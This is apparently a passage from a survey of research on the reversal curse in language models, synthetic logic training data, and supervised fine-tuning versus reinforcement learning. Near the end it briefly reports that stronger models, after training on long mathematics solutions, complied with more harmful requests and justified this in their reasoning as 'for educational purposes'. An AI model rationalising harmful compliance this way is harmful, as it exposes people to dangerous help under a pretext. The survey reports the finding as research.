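To answer the reverse question, the model must assign a high probability to p(Alice | "Bob's wife is"), a term that is not in the loss. The model is trained to predict "Alice" in the training sentence, but only at the start, before "Bob" appears.

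Berglund and colleagues call the resulting update "myopic". It may change what the model stores about Alice so that it leads to Bob, but nothing makes it change what the model stores about Bob. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training strengthens the link from A to B but not the separate link from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer is no better than chance.

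The information is still in the model, in a sense. By Bayes' rule,

p(Alice | husband is Bob) = p(Alice) × p(Bob | Alice) / sum over all names of p(name) × p(Bob | name)

A model that reasons before answering could go through the women it knows and check whose husband is Bob, which it does not do when it answers directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking before answering improved GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. This is consistent with such a search, though thinking may help recall in other ways.

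### Facts in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given the statement and three solved examples, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed nearly every fact. Both names are in the prompt, so the model can find one and copy the other. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 11 open-weight models read two relationships and answered questions about a third. The larger models did this reliably in most settings, including with made-up names. Smaller models can still confuse a relation with its inverse. On multiple-choice questions that didn't describe the relations, the best of five small models in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) scored below 40% on a combined measure of accuracy.

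*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities with putting the entire training set in its prompt. The model chose the right name almost every time with the facts in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four names would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Fine-tuning had therefore failed to teach it the reverse direction and had also taught it a misleading preference.

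Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". Accuracy with the facts in the prompt also fell when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge about 110 categories. The fine-tuned model then reversed some of them without help, perhaps because other facts gave it another way to reach the answer. For example, a model asked to reverse "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings. Neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the training set.

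Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason about facts in its prompt to improve how it generalises from fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data and write out what followed from it, including reversals, and added these sentences to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with the facts in its prompt, and often better.

### Adding reversed text

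Reversing the text mechanically takes less work. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each passage both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" becomes "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". The reversed sentence is false in English, but it makes the model predict the composer from the work. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text with the same amount of computation.

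Such results are weak evidence about whether a model has learned a rule, because it has already trained on the direction being tested. A better test is to train a model on many facts in both directions and a few in only one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) did this with 20,000 facts about abstract symbols, showing the model 19,800 in both directions and 200 only forwards. With ordinary next-token training, the model got almost none of the 200 right in reverse. Reversed text evidently fixed the failure only for the facts it covered, which seriously limits synthetic data as a remedy.

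### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to repair the failure without training on the reverse question. They paired names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on three kinds of question for each couple:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (repeated six times)
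- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" Accuracy was about 50%, compared with almost zero for a model trained only on the forward fact. The result was similar for parents and children, who were also paired one to one.

The idea of coverage from the two-step experiments helps explain this. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a context, since asking for either's name gives "Bob". A learner that treats them as interchangeable can turn the second training question into the test question, so the recipe in effect brings the reverse question within 1-coverage.

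Ma and colleagues also prove that statements such as "the name of Alice is Alice" can be enough for a one-layer model. In their setting, training favours the table of links with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. Here is a simplified version with one couple, where x is the link needed for the reverse question:

| | From Alice | From Bob |
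|---|---|---|
| To Alice | 1 | x |
| To Bob | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this table is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). It is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the reverse link. Without the two identity statements, the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob links are 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, so the solution with the smallest norm leaves the reverse link at 0.

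The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". It also does not predict the Llama results, where plain identity statements failed completely and only the version with "Alice's husband" worked. Even then, the model first learned the shortcut of repeating the name in the question ("The wife of Bob is? Bob"). Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and about 10% for three-token names.

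Every couple had its own bridge sentence, so the 50% does not show that the model learned a general rule about husbands and wives. Ma and colleagues could test for such a rule by leaving out "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for some couples and checking whether the model still reverses the facts about those couples.

### Filling in hidden words

BERT and similar models learn by filling in hidden words. If training hides the first name in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model has to predict Alice from Bob, which next-token training never requires. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared this method with a version for ordinary language models, where each full sentence follows a copy of itself with words hidden. They use "source" for the first entity in the forward fact, A. The table gives accuracy on reverse questions.

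| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Next-token training with masked copies | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that these methods work only if the model sometimes has to predict the source. Reading words on both sides is not enough, and the order of the words mattered less than what the model had to predict. In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid B, and the model failed even on the forward question, although B had been visible in every example.

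The models must have learned from other facts how "more dangerous" and "less dangerous" correspond. They did not simply associate the two entities, because after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". Hiding "femp" in the training sentence does not produce the reverse question either, since that question has a different word order and uses "less dangerous".

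Jeon and colleagues explain the change of word order. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. In a one-layer version, the support that B gives to the answer A is

support = attention paid to B × stored link from B to A

The stored link does not depend on the words' positions, so training in one order strengthens the link in both. Jeon and colleagues trained such models only on forward pairs of letters, and the models got 34% to 56% of the reversed pairs right, while a left-to-right model got none. But these pairs involve no relation such as "husband", so the experiment tests only whether models can swap the order of a pair. Jeon and colleagues do not explain how models learn inverse relations or when models might reverse too much.

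Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single stored fact that served both directions, but did not find one. The model's internal state when predicting B from A was far from its state when predicting A from B. With masked copies, a linear classifier given the step from one fact to another could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. This suggests that the model stores two separate entries, though a linear test could miss a more complicated connection. The finding is consistent with the shared link in Jeon's model, which always runs from B to A, in either word order. The link from A to B is a separate entry there too.

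### Whether a model can learn the rule

Ordinary overfitting cannot explain the reversal curse. GPT-3 correctly answered 96.7% of newly worded questions when the description came first in both training and testing, so it had not just memorised sentences. Nearly all the drop in accuracy came from changing the direction, which counts as distribution shift. For any particular fact, the training data has a gap in coverage because it lacks one direction, and adding that direction fixes the behaviour. But a shortage of examples of the general pattern is not a good explanation, because training on 19,800 examples of reversible facts did not teach Coda-Forno's next-token model to reverse the rest.

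A transformer can learn the rule under some conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained a standard transformer on many facts in both directions and tested it on others it had seen in only one. The model usually ranked the right answer first or close to it when each entity was a single symbol with its own representation, but its accuracy was 0.0% when entities had two-part names, as people do. They suggest that a model represents a person differently as the subject of a question and as the answer, and that similar names interfere with each other during learning. The effect of name length on the Identity Bridge fits this account.

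How training presents the facts also matters. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained models on paths through artificial worlds where a move left undoes a move right. Models trained on paths that showed every intermediate position fitted their training data perfectly but did no better than chance on reverse moves that had been left out. Models trained on the same paths with the intermediate positions hidden got at least 93% of those moves right. To predict the end of such a path, a model has to use the result of one move as the start of the next, which encourages it to represent a position the same way in both roles.

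Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect in four language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They compared sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in between, with the more usual phrasing, which names that person. Models trained on the shorter phrasing correctly answered 45% of held-out questions about predecessors and successors, while those trained on the usual phrasing answered almost none. Neither phrasing worked for parents and children. In simulated families, a small model reversed 99% of held-out facts when every parent had one child, 63% when one parent in ten had a second, and at most 3% when three-quarters or more did. The model apparently failed to learn the rule when exceptions were frequent, even though each reverse question still had a correct answer.

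## Synthetic logic problems made to fill gaps in training data

Training on reversed text helped only with the facts it covered, because a model can't infer who one person married from facts about another couple. Added data seems more promising for argument forms, because modus tollens works the same way for any two statements and a program can write as many modus tollens problems as a developer wants. If models lack examples of a form, training on these problems should also help with arguments written by people.

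### Counterexamples in ordinary training data

Older work on shortcuts suggests that a small number of the right examples can matter a lot. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for three shortcuts that models may use to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model may accept any conclusion that reuses the premise's words, such as inferring "the judge thanked the lawyer" from "the lawyer thanked the judge". It may accept any unbroken run of words from the premise, such as inferring "the pupil laughed" from "the teacher beside the pupil laughed". Or it may accept any complete clause in the premise, such as inferring "the train is late" from "if the train is late, Maria will walk". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on problems where these shortcuts give the wrong answer.

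Pre-trained models handled misleading cues better than models trained from scratch. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced this advantage to a small number of counterexamples in the training set, where following the cue gives the wrong answer. When counterexamples were scarce, the pre-trained models did as badly as the others. Pre-training helped them learn more from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some. A developer who knows which counterexamples are missing could therefore try to write them.

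### How a program writes a logic problem

Most generators follow roughly the same steps.

1. **Choose the rules.** Suppose they are modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism.
2. **Sample a proof.** From "if A then B" and "not B", modus tollens gives "not A". Together with "A or C", this gives C by disjunctive syllogism. The three premises and the conclusion C form the problem, and the proof becomes its worked solution.
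3. **Add irrelevant premises.** One might be "if A and D then E".
4. **Make unprovable cases.** Without the premise "not B", C no longer follows, and the right answer changes to "unknown".
5. **Put it into words.** As in JustLogic, the program replaces each letter with a statement and varies the wording of each formula, for example with "A leads to B".
6. **Check the answer.** An irrelevant premise can accidentally complete a second proof or contradict another premise, so the program has to work out what follows from the finished set.

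*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to problems that mix rules with arithmetic. Its program works backwards from the question to build a proof, rejects any added premise that causes a conflict, and then works forwards to compute the answer. A language model then rewrites the template sentences in more natural English. This makes the answers less certain, because a rewrite can change the meaning of a premise after the program has computed the answer.

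### Additional Logic Training

The best-documented attempt to improve a general model in this way dates from 2024. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, call their method Additional Logic Training. They based their problems on four principles:

- The subject matter should be arbitrary, so that a model can't tie a rule to particular topics. They used a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.
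- The problems should show when a conclusion does not follow. In early tests, models trained to derive C from "A and B" and "if A and B then C" often derived it from A alone. Many of the irrelevant premises are therefore near copies of real ones with a piece missing.
- The proofs should cover many rules and lengths. A small set of basic rules is enough in theory, because Gödel proved that they can derive every valid conclusion in first-order logic. But models have trouble with long proofs, so Morishita and colleagues added common compound rules such as contraposition (from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A"). This gave about 50 rules, in proofs of one to eight steps.
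- Each formula should have many possible wordings.

They trained Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 problems for one pass, about 0.1 billion tokens. The models' original training used over 15 trillion tokens. The table gives average scores on existing benchmarks when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
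| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Other (mostly common sense and science) | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

These are large gains for so little training. To find out what produced them, Morishita and colleagues removed one feature of the data at a time and retrained the 8B model.

| Training data | Average on nine logic benchmarks |
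|---|---|
| No additional training | 42.8 |
| Full set | 52.2 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 52.2 |
| One wording per formula | 52.2 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 |
| No irrelevant premises | 49.9 |

The comparison of two rules with about 50 is the most relevant to rare patterns. The reduced set kept only two rules for implication, so it presumably left out contraposition, the basis of modus tollens. The model trained on it still gained 7.6 points, compared with 9.4 for the full set, so the other 48 or so rules added only 1.8 points. RuleTaker, another synthetic dataset with just two rules, raised the logic average to only 46.8, so how the problems are built can matter more than how many rules they cover.

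An average over nine benchmarks also doesn't show which kinds of problems account for the 1.8-point difference. If the model trained on two rules lost most of those points on problems that need contraposition, that would be good evidence that the full set had supplied a missing pattern. If it did slightly worse on every kind of problem, that would suggest that variety has some more general benefit.

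Morishita and colleagues conclude that all their principles are indispensable, because removing any feature lowered the average over all benchmarks. The logic scores don't support this conclusion for vocabulary or wording. Scores on the "other" benchmarks fell by about two points in all five reduced versions, to below where the model started. The similar size of these falls suggests a common cause, such as some difference in training or testing. When they cut the vocabulary, the fall on these benchmarks accounts for most of the drop in the overall average.

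### What a higher score could mean

A gain after training on synthetic problems has at least three possible explanations. The problems may have taught the model a pattern it lacked. They may have brought out an ability the model already had but seldom used. Or the model may have learned regularities in how the problems were generated, such as the link between the number of rules and the answer in SimpleLogic. Each explanation predicts different results on further tests.

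| Test after training | Missing pattern supplied | Dormant ability brought out | Generator's regularities learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, same generator | Better | Better | Better |
| Rules left out of training, same generator | No better | Better | Better |
| Same rules, different generator | Better | Better | No better |
| Natural text that needs the rules | Better | Better | No better |

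The predictions are not strict. A model can learn a missing pattern from related ones, as small models did with phrases like "a beautiful five days", so improvement on a rule left out of training does not prove that the model had the ability before that training. Two generators can also share a regularity, so it is useful to test the model on natural text as well.

Learning the expected answer format can raise a model's score a lot without any improvement in reasoning. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical ...*, trained small models from scratch on either web text or program code, then gave them logic problems with three possible answers. The models trained on web text scored zero, and most of those trained on code scored 29% to 35%, which is about what guessing would score. Of two published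 outputs from the web-text model, one began with one of the three answers and the other with a word that was not an option, and both then repeated phrases from the prompt.

The same problem affects one of the largest gains in *LogiNumSynth*. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on LogiQA, a set of exam questions, rose from 12.9% to 23.4%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model may only have learned to choose an option more often.

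Much of the evidence on Additional Logic Training suggests that it brought out an ability the model already had. One problem that Llama 3.1 70B got right only after the training states that cats are afraid of sheep and that Jessica is a cat, then asks whether Jessica is afraid of sheep. A model of that size had almost certainly seen examples of this inference before. The 70B model also improved from 84.0% to 95.7% on a test of abduction, which means finding the best explanation for an observation, although the training problems contained only deduction. Removing most of the rules had only a small effect, which also fits this explanation.

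### New rules and new generators

Testing a model on new rules and new subjects is easier when a program creates the rules as well as the problems. In *SLR*, by Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), the model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and writes a rule, as a short program, that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". The generator picks a hidden rule, creates random trains, and uses the rule to label them. To mark an answer, it runs the model's rule on every train and accepts any rule that sorts them all correctly, even if it differs from the hidden one.

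In the easiest levels, each eastbound train is paired with a westbound train that differs only in the features relevant to the rule. Much like the paired problems that Vompa and Tammet used, these pairs make it harder to succeed with a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,000 of these problems and trained Qwen3 8B in a similar way. They tested both models on new problems about trains, similar problems about houses, and CLUTRR, an older benchmark in which a model reads a short story about a family and works out how two people are related.

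| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train problems, second of four difficulty tiers | 7% | 54% | 14% | 43% |
| House problems | 10.3% | 42.3% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| CLUTRR | 25.5% | 32.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

The gains shrink as the test problems become less like the training problems, and Qwen's are small on problems that aren't about trains. This suggests that much of what Qwen learned was specific to trains. Llama's result on houses is better evidence of a general skill, although the same system generated those problems. None of the hidden rules in the test appeared in training, but they use the same features and logical building blocks, so they don't require new forms of argument.

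Part of Llama's gain came from writing valid programs, since only 80% of its rules were valid before training and all of them were afterwards. The rest does not seem to come from Llama using an existing ability more reliably. If the original model could already find the rules some of the time, it should succeed when given several tries. But with eight tries per problem it scored 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 20, which adds up the share of problems solved at each level, while the fine-tuned model scored 8.2 with one try. Eight tries might miss an ability the model uses very rarely, but the comparison is a useful control that the other experiments lack.

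### Transfer to natural text

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on invented facts helps models answer real questions that combine several facts. They trained four small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning, using 10,000 problems from each of four generators. One generator asks about fictional people ("Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?"), and the others produce arithmetic problems, family trees and Knights and Knaves puzzles. They tested the models on five sets of multi-step questions, mostly based on Wikipedia, with all the necessary facts in the prompt.

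Models improved on all five sets, whichever generator produced their training problems. The smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, gained the most. After training on the problems about fictional people, its scores rose by between 56% and 131%. The models also improved on new synthetic problems that needed more steps than any in their training. Their written reasoning on real questions contained more of the correct intermediate answers.

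The models did not improve by learning facts, because invented facts can't answer questions about real towns and companies. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of combining knowledge. But the results would be explained equally well if training had brought out an ability the models already had, particularly because the Qwen3 and Phi models had already trained on a lot of synthetic reasoning data. If the problems had supplied one missing pattern, we would also expect the results to differ more between the four generators, since a Knights and Knaves puzzle has little in common with a question about a nephew.

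Kabra and colleagues checked for format effects by training the same models with rewards only for putting an answer between the required markers. On HotpotQA, one of the five sets, Qwen2.5 1.5B's score rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of its apparent progress elsewhere could therefore be formatting. Qwen3 0.6B's score barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.38, whereas training that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems raised it to 0.48.

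They also say that the format reward did not help the larger Qwen3 model, but its score rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with that reward, compared with 0.67 after the arithmetic training. Random variation may explain part of the rise to 0.64. Still, the evidence for a reasoning gain on this test is much weaker for the larger model than for the smaller one.

If synthetic problems work by supplying a missing pattern, practice on one kind of inference should help most with tests of that kind. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared training on deduction, induction and abduction. The deduction problems involve finding truth values that satisfy a formula, the induction problems involve predicting the next number in a sequence, and the abduction problems involve identifying which assumptions would make a goal true.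 They had two larger models write solutions to about 16,000 problems and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on these solutions, one kind at a time or all together. The tests included detective stories, claims from Twitter and Wikipedia, and logic problems in everyday English.

The largest gain on these tests was 14.6 points. Training on deduction gave both models their best average. It also beat training on abduction on the detective stories, although these call for abduction. The best scores on the stories were 26.2% for Llama and 44.5% for Qwen after training on deduction, compared with 21.5% and 38.6% after training on abduction. Some other factor evidently mattered more than matching the training pattern to the test pattern.

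The low quality of the solutions makes a missing pattern an even less likely explanation. The best averages came from training on deduction solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B, which got only 33% of the deduction test problems right. Cao and colleagues did not remove wrong solutions, so if the model did about as well on the training problems, roughly two-thirds of these solutions reached a wrong answer. One published example suggests that the students may have learned to work through premises more carefully. The original Llama model reversed an implication to reach a definite answer, while a version trained on deduction correctly answered that the conclusion was uncertain.

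### How many examples are enough

None of these experiments shows how many examples of a rare argument form a model needs. Additional Logic Training used 100,000 problems, about two-thirds of them with a proof or disproof. Even if each proof used only one rule and the rules were equally common, a model would see more than 1,000 examples of each rule. Kabra and colleagues found that scores on real questions were still rising after 10,000 problems, but they did not count examples by pattern.

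Earlier results suggest that the number of examples a model needs depends on what it has already learned. In the inoculation experiments, a hundred examples were enough to teach a model to ignore an irrelevant phrase, but BERT needed about 10,000 to learn to compare numbers and still failed on a new range of numbers. Tu and colleagues also studied a small set of counterexamples, which helped only pre-trained models.

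A direct test would add 10, 100 or 1,000 modus tollens problems to otherwise identical training sets, then measure accuracy on problems from a different generator and on natural text. A sharp rise in accuracy after the first ten would suggest the model already had the ability. A slow rise that continued to 1,000 would better fit the explanation that the model had lacked the pattern, provided the rise also appeared on natural text.

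### Forgetting and narrow gains

Synthetic training can also make a model worse. Morishita and colleagues used an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) that discourages large changes from the original weights. To test its effect, they trained the 8B model on PARARULE-Plus, an older synthetic dataset, with and without this optimiser. The model's overall average fell from 47.9 to 43.5 without it and was 48.1 with it. They did not report the same comparison for their own problems.

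They suggest that invented facts had displaced real ones, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed (65.3% to 64.9%). The mathematics score fell from 39.6 to 29.1, and the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 36.5 to 6.3 in the version where the model had to write out its reasoning without solved examples. The model therefore seems to have kept its knowledge but lost some of its ability to produce a useful written solution.

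The choice of teacher can also reduce accuracy. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy on the symbolic problems fell in 43 of 48 comparisons, although the same solutions led to its best average on natural-language tests. Combining the three kinds of training led to lower scores on those tests than using any one kind alone. The gains also varied between tests. Across 64 combinations of model, teacher, training data and method, scores improved 50 times on a test of everyday explanations and 41 times on the logic problems in everyday English.

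The same training data can help two models on different tests. Fine-tuning on the *LogiNumSynth* problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on those everyday-English logic problems by 10.2 points, but Llama 3.2 1B's by only 0.5. On LogiQA, Llama gained 10.5 points and Qwen 1.7. Real examples may still be the better choice where suitable ones exist. Kabra and colleagues found that training on real multi-step questions improved performance on such questions more than training on any of their synthetic problems did.

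## Rare solution methods in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model learns from added problems also depends on how developers train it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates solutions that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts the problems itself and receives a reward for correct answers. RL has a reputation for producing more general skills than SFT. One proposed reason is that SFT data contain too few examples of unusual solution methods.

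### A card game and a navigation test

The best-known evidence for RL's advantage comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. For example, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king give 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 under the training rule. The same expression gives 33 under the test rule, so the player needs a different one, such as (13 − 6 + 1) × 3.

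In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. Chu and colleagues trained it to answer with compass directions such as "north" and tested it with relative ones such as "slightly left". In both tasks, they first gave the model some SFT, then continued from the same point with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of hands solved or navigation steps that were correct.

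| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Much of the difference arises because SFT lowered performance, since RL raised the card game score by only about three points. The navigation score of 1.3% is far below what random guessing among the six possible actions would achieve, which suggests that the model kept answering with compass directions.

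RL succeeded more clearly when the streets changed but the rules did not. After training on New York routes, the model was tested on a small set of 18 routes around the world. Its score rose from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes) with RL and fell to 11.1% (2 routes) with SFT.

During RL, a checking program told the model whether its answer was right and let it try again. RL improved the new-rule score by 5.99 points with ten tries per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one. The main SFT data contained only correct first answers, so Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples with mistakes and feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, which they attributed to SFT itself rather than its data. But every example still used the same rule for face cards, so the experiment did not test whether more varied rules would have helped. The test hands also required arithmetic with numbers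 above 10, which training never included.

### Memorisation in Knights and Knaves puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues looked for memorisation more directly. They compared RL on Knights and Knaves puzzles with SFT on the starting model's shortest correct solutions. During training, they tracked accuracy on new puzzles and the memorisation score, the share of training puzzles that a model solves only in their original form. SFT raised the score quickly but accuracy only slightly. RL raised accuracy much further, while the score barely increased or even fell.

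This is the best evidence that SFT leads to more memorisation, but the solutions used for training also differed between SFT and RL. The starting model solved 40% of three-person puzzles and 2% of seven-person ones, so its filtered solutions used for SFT probably included few for the larger puzzles. In RL, the model generates new solutions as it improves. These solutions also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 and included more checking, while the SFT data favoured short solutions.

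The score also favours an accurate model. Unreliable reasoning alone can produce a score of 0.25 at 50% accuracy, but only 0.10 at 89%, which is the RL model's average accuracy on test puzzles.

### Varying the instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained the models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the prompt so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down, and so on. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original words and none with the numbers.

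To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions in the prompt but graded the answers by the old ones, and Qwen scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new instructions and answered in the words it had learned. Because the instructions had never varied during training, ignoring them had never caused an error.

They then varied the instructions during training, using random words for the moves in Sokoban and several values for the face cards. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on the card game.

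| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Other numbers from 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% |
| SFT on worked solutions, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| SFT on worked solutions, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% |

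Varying the rules taught the model to read the instruction, but only worked solutions let it handle unfamiliar numbers. The test by Chu and colleagues had combined these two difficulties. RL still did better than SFT on five-card hands, scoring 37% against 23% for the best SFT model.

These results do not show that SFT can replace RL, because RL had helped to produce the general method that SFT passed on. Lin and colleagues took the worked solutions from a model they had already trained on the same task with RL, and they discarded its wrong answers.

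### Longer training and better solutions

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some experiments stop SFT too early. The researchers trained Qwen3 14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, Qwen3 14B had improved in mathematics but gained little on some other tests and got worse on others. With more passes, several of these other scores dipped and then rose above their starting point. After eight passes, accuracy on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

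In another comparison with the same amount of training, a model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes through 2,500 problems and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Kopiczko and colleagues found the same advantage for repetition. Performance fell broadly, including in mathematics, mainly when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, did not lower it during training and made 16 passes. Overfitting was therefore possible but required unusually aggressive training.

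The quality of the solutions mattered too. Accuracy on the science questions fell to 38.4% after training on the same problems with short human solutions of mixed quality. Training on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, raised it to 53.0%. SFT on a narrow subject can therefore still transfer.

The starting model also has to be strong enough. Qwen3 1.7B gained little or nothing from training on the mathematics solutions, even in mathematics. Ren and colleagues think that weaker models copy the length of the solutions without learning the procedures in them. Stronger models learned more, but after training on long mathematics solutions they also complied with more harmful requests, often after writing justifications such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning.

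Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods used different amounts of total computation.

### Matching the amount of data

RL usually learns from several attempts at each problem, while SFT often learns from one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains RL's advantage in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each during RL. They then tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and 12 others on subjects such as science, planning and flight booking.

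RL raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the 12 other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, Hou and colleagues first used one correct solution per problem, written either by the stronger Qwen3 14B or by the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5 7B. Training on either dataset gave mathematics scores similar to RL's but lower scores on the other benchmarks. Hou and colleagues then increased the number of solutions to about 138,000, matching the number of attempts in RL. The table gives the averages on the 12 other benchmarks.

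| Source of the SFT solutions | About 15,000 solutions | About 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3 14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough data from the RL-trained model, SFT matched RL's 43.8. But the large dataset from Qwen3 14B led to a lower score than the small one from the RL-trained model, so size alone was not enough. As in the work by Lin and colleagues, SFT caught up with RL by imitating the RL-trained model's outputs.

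The best mixture beat RL by 0.6 points. The standard error of that difference is also about 0.6, even without counting variation between training runs, so the result is better described as a tie. With a different starting model, Qwen3 8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

About 71% of the solutions in the large datasets reached wrong answers. Hou and colleagues included these solutions because RL also uses failed attempts, and found that they improved the general average. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct solutions hardly changed the average (43.4 instead of 43.7), which Hou and colleagues attribute to useful intermediate steps in the wrong solutions. One language model judged the reasoning entirely or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of these solutions, and another did so in 82%.

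Hou and colleagues also tested whether the larger datasets helped only by adding computation. When they repeated smaller sets of solutions to keep the amount of training about equal, general performance fell. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that long solutions from a stronger model are hard to fit and benefit from repetition, while solutions from a version of the same model are easier to learn in one pass.

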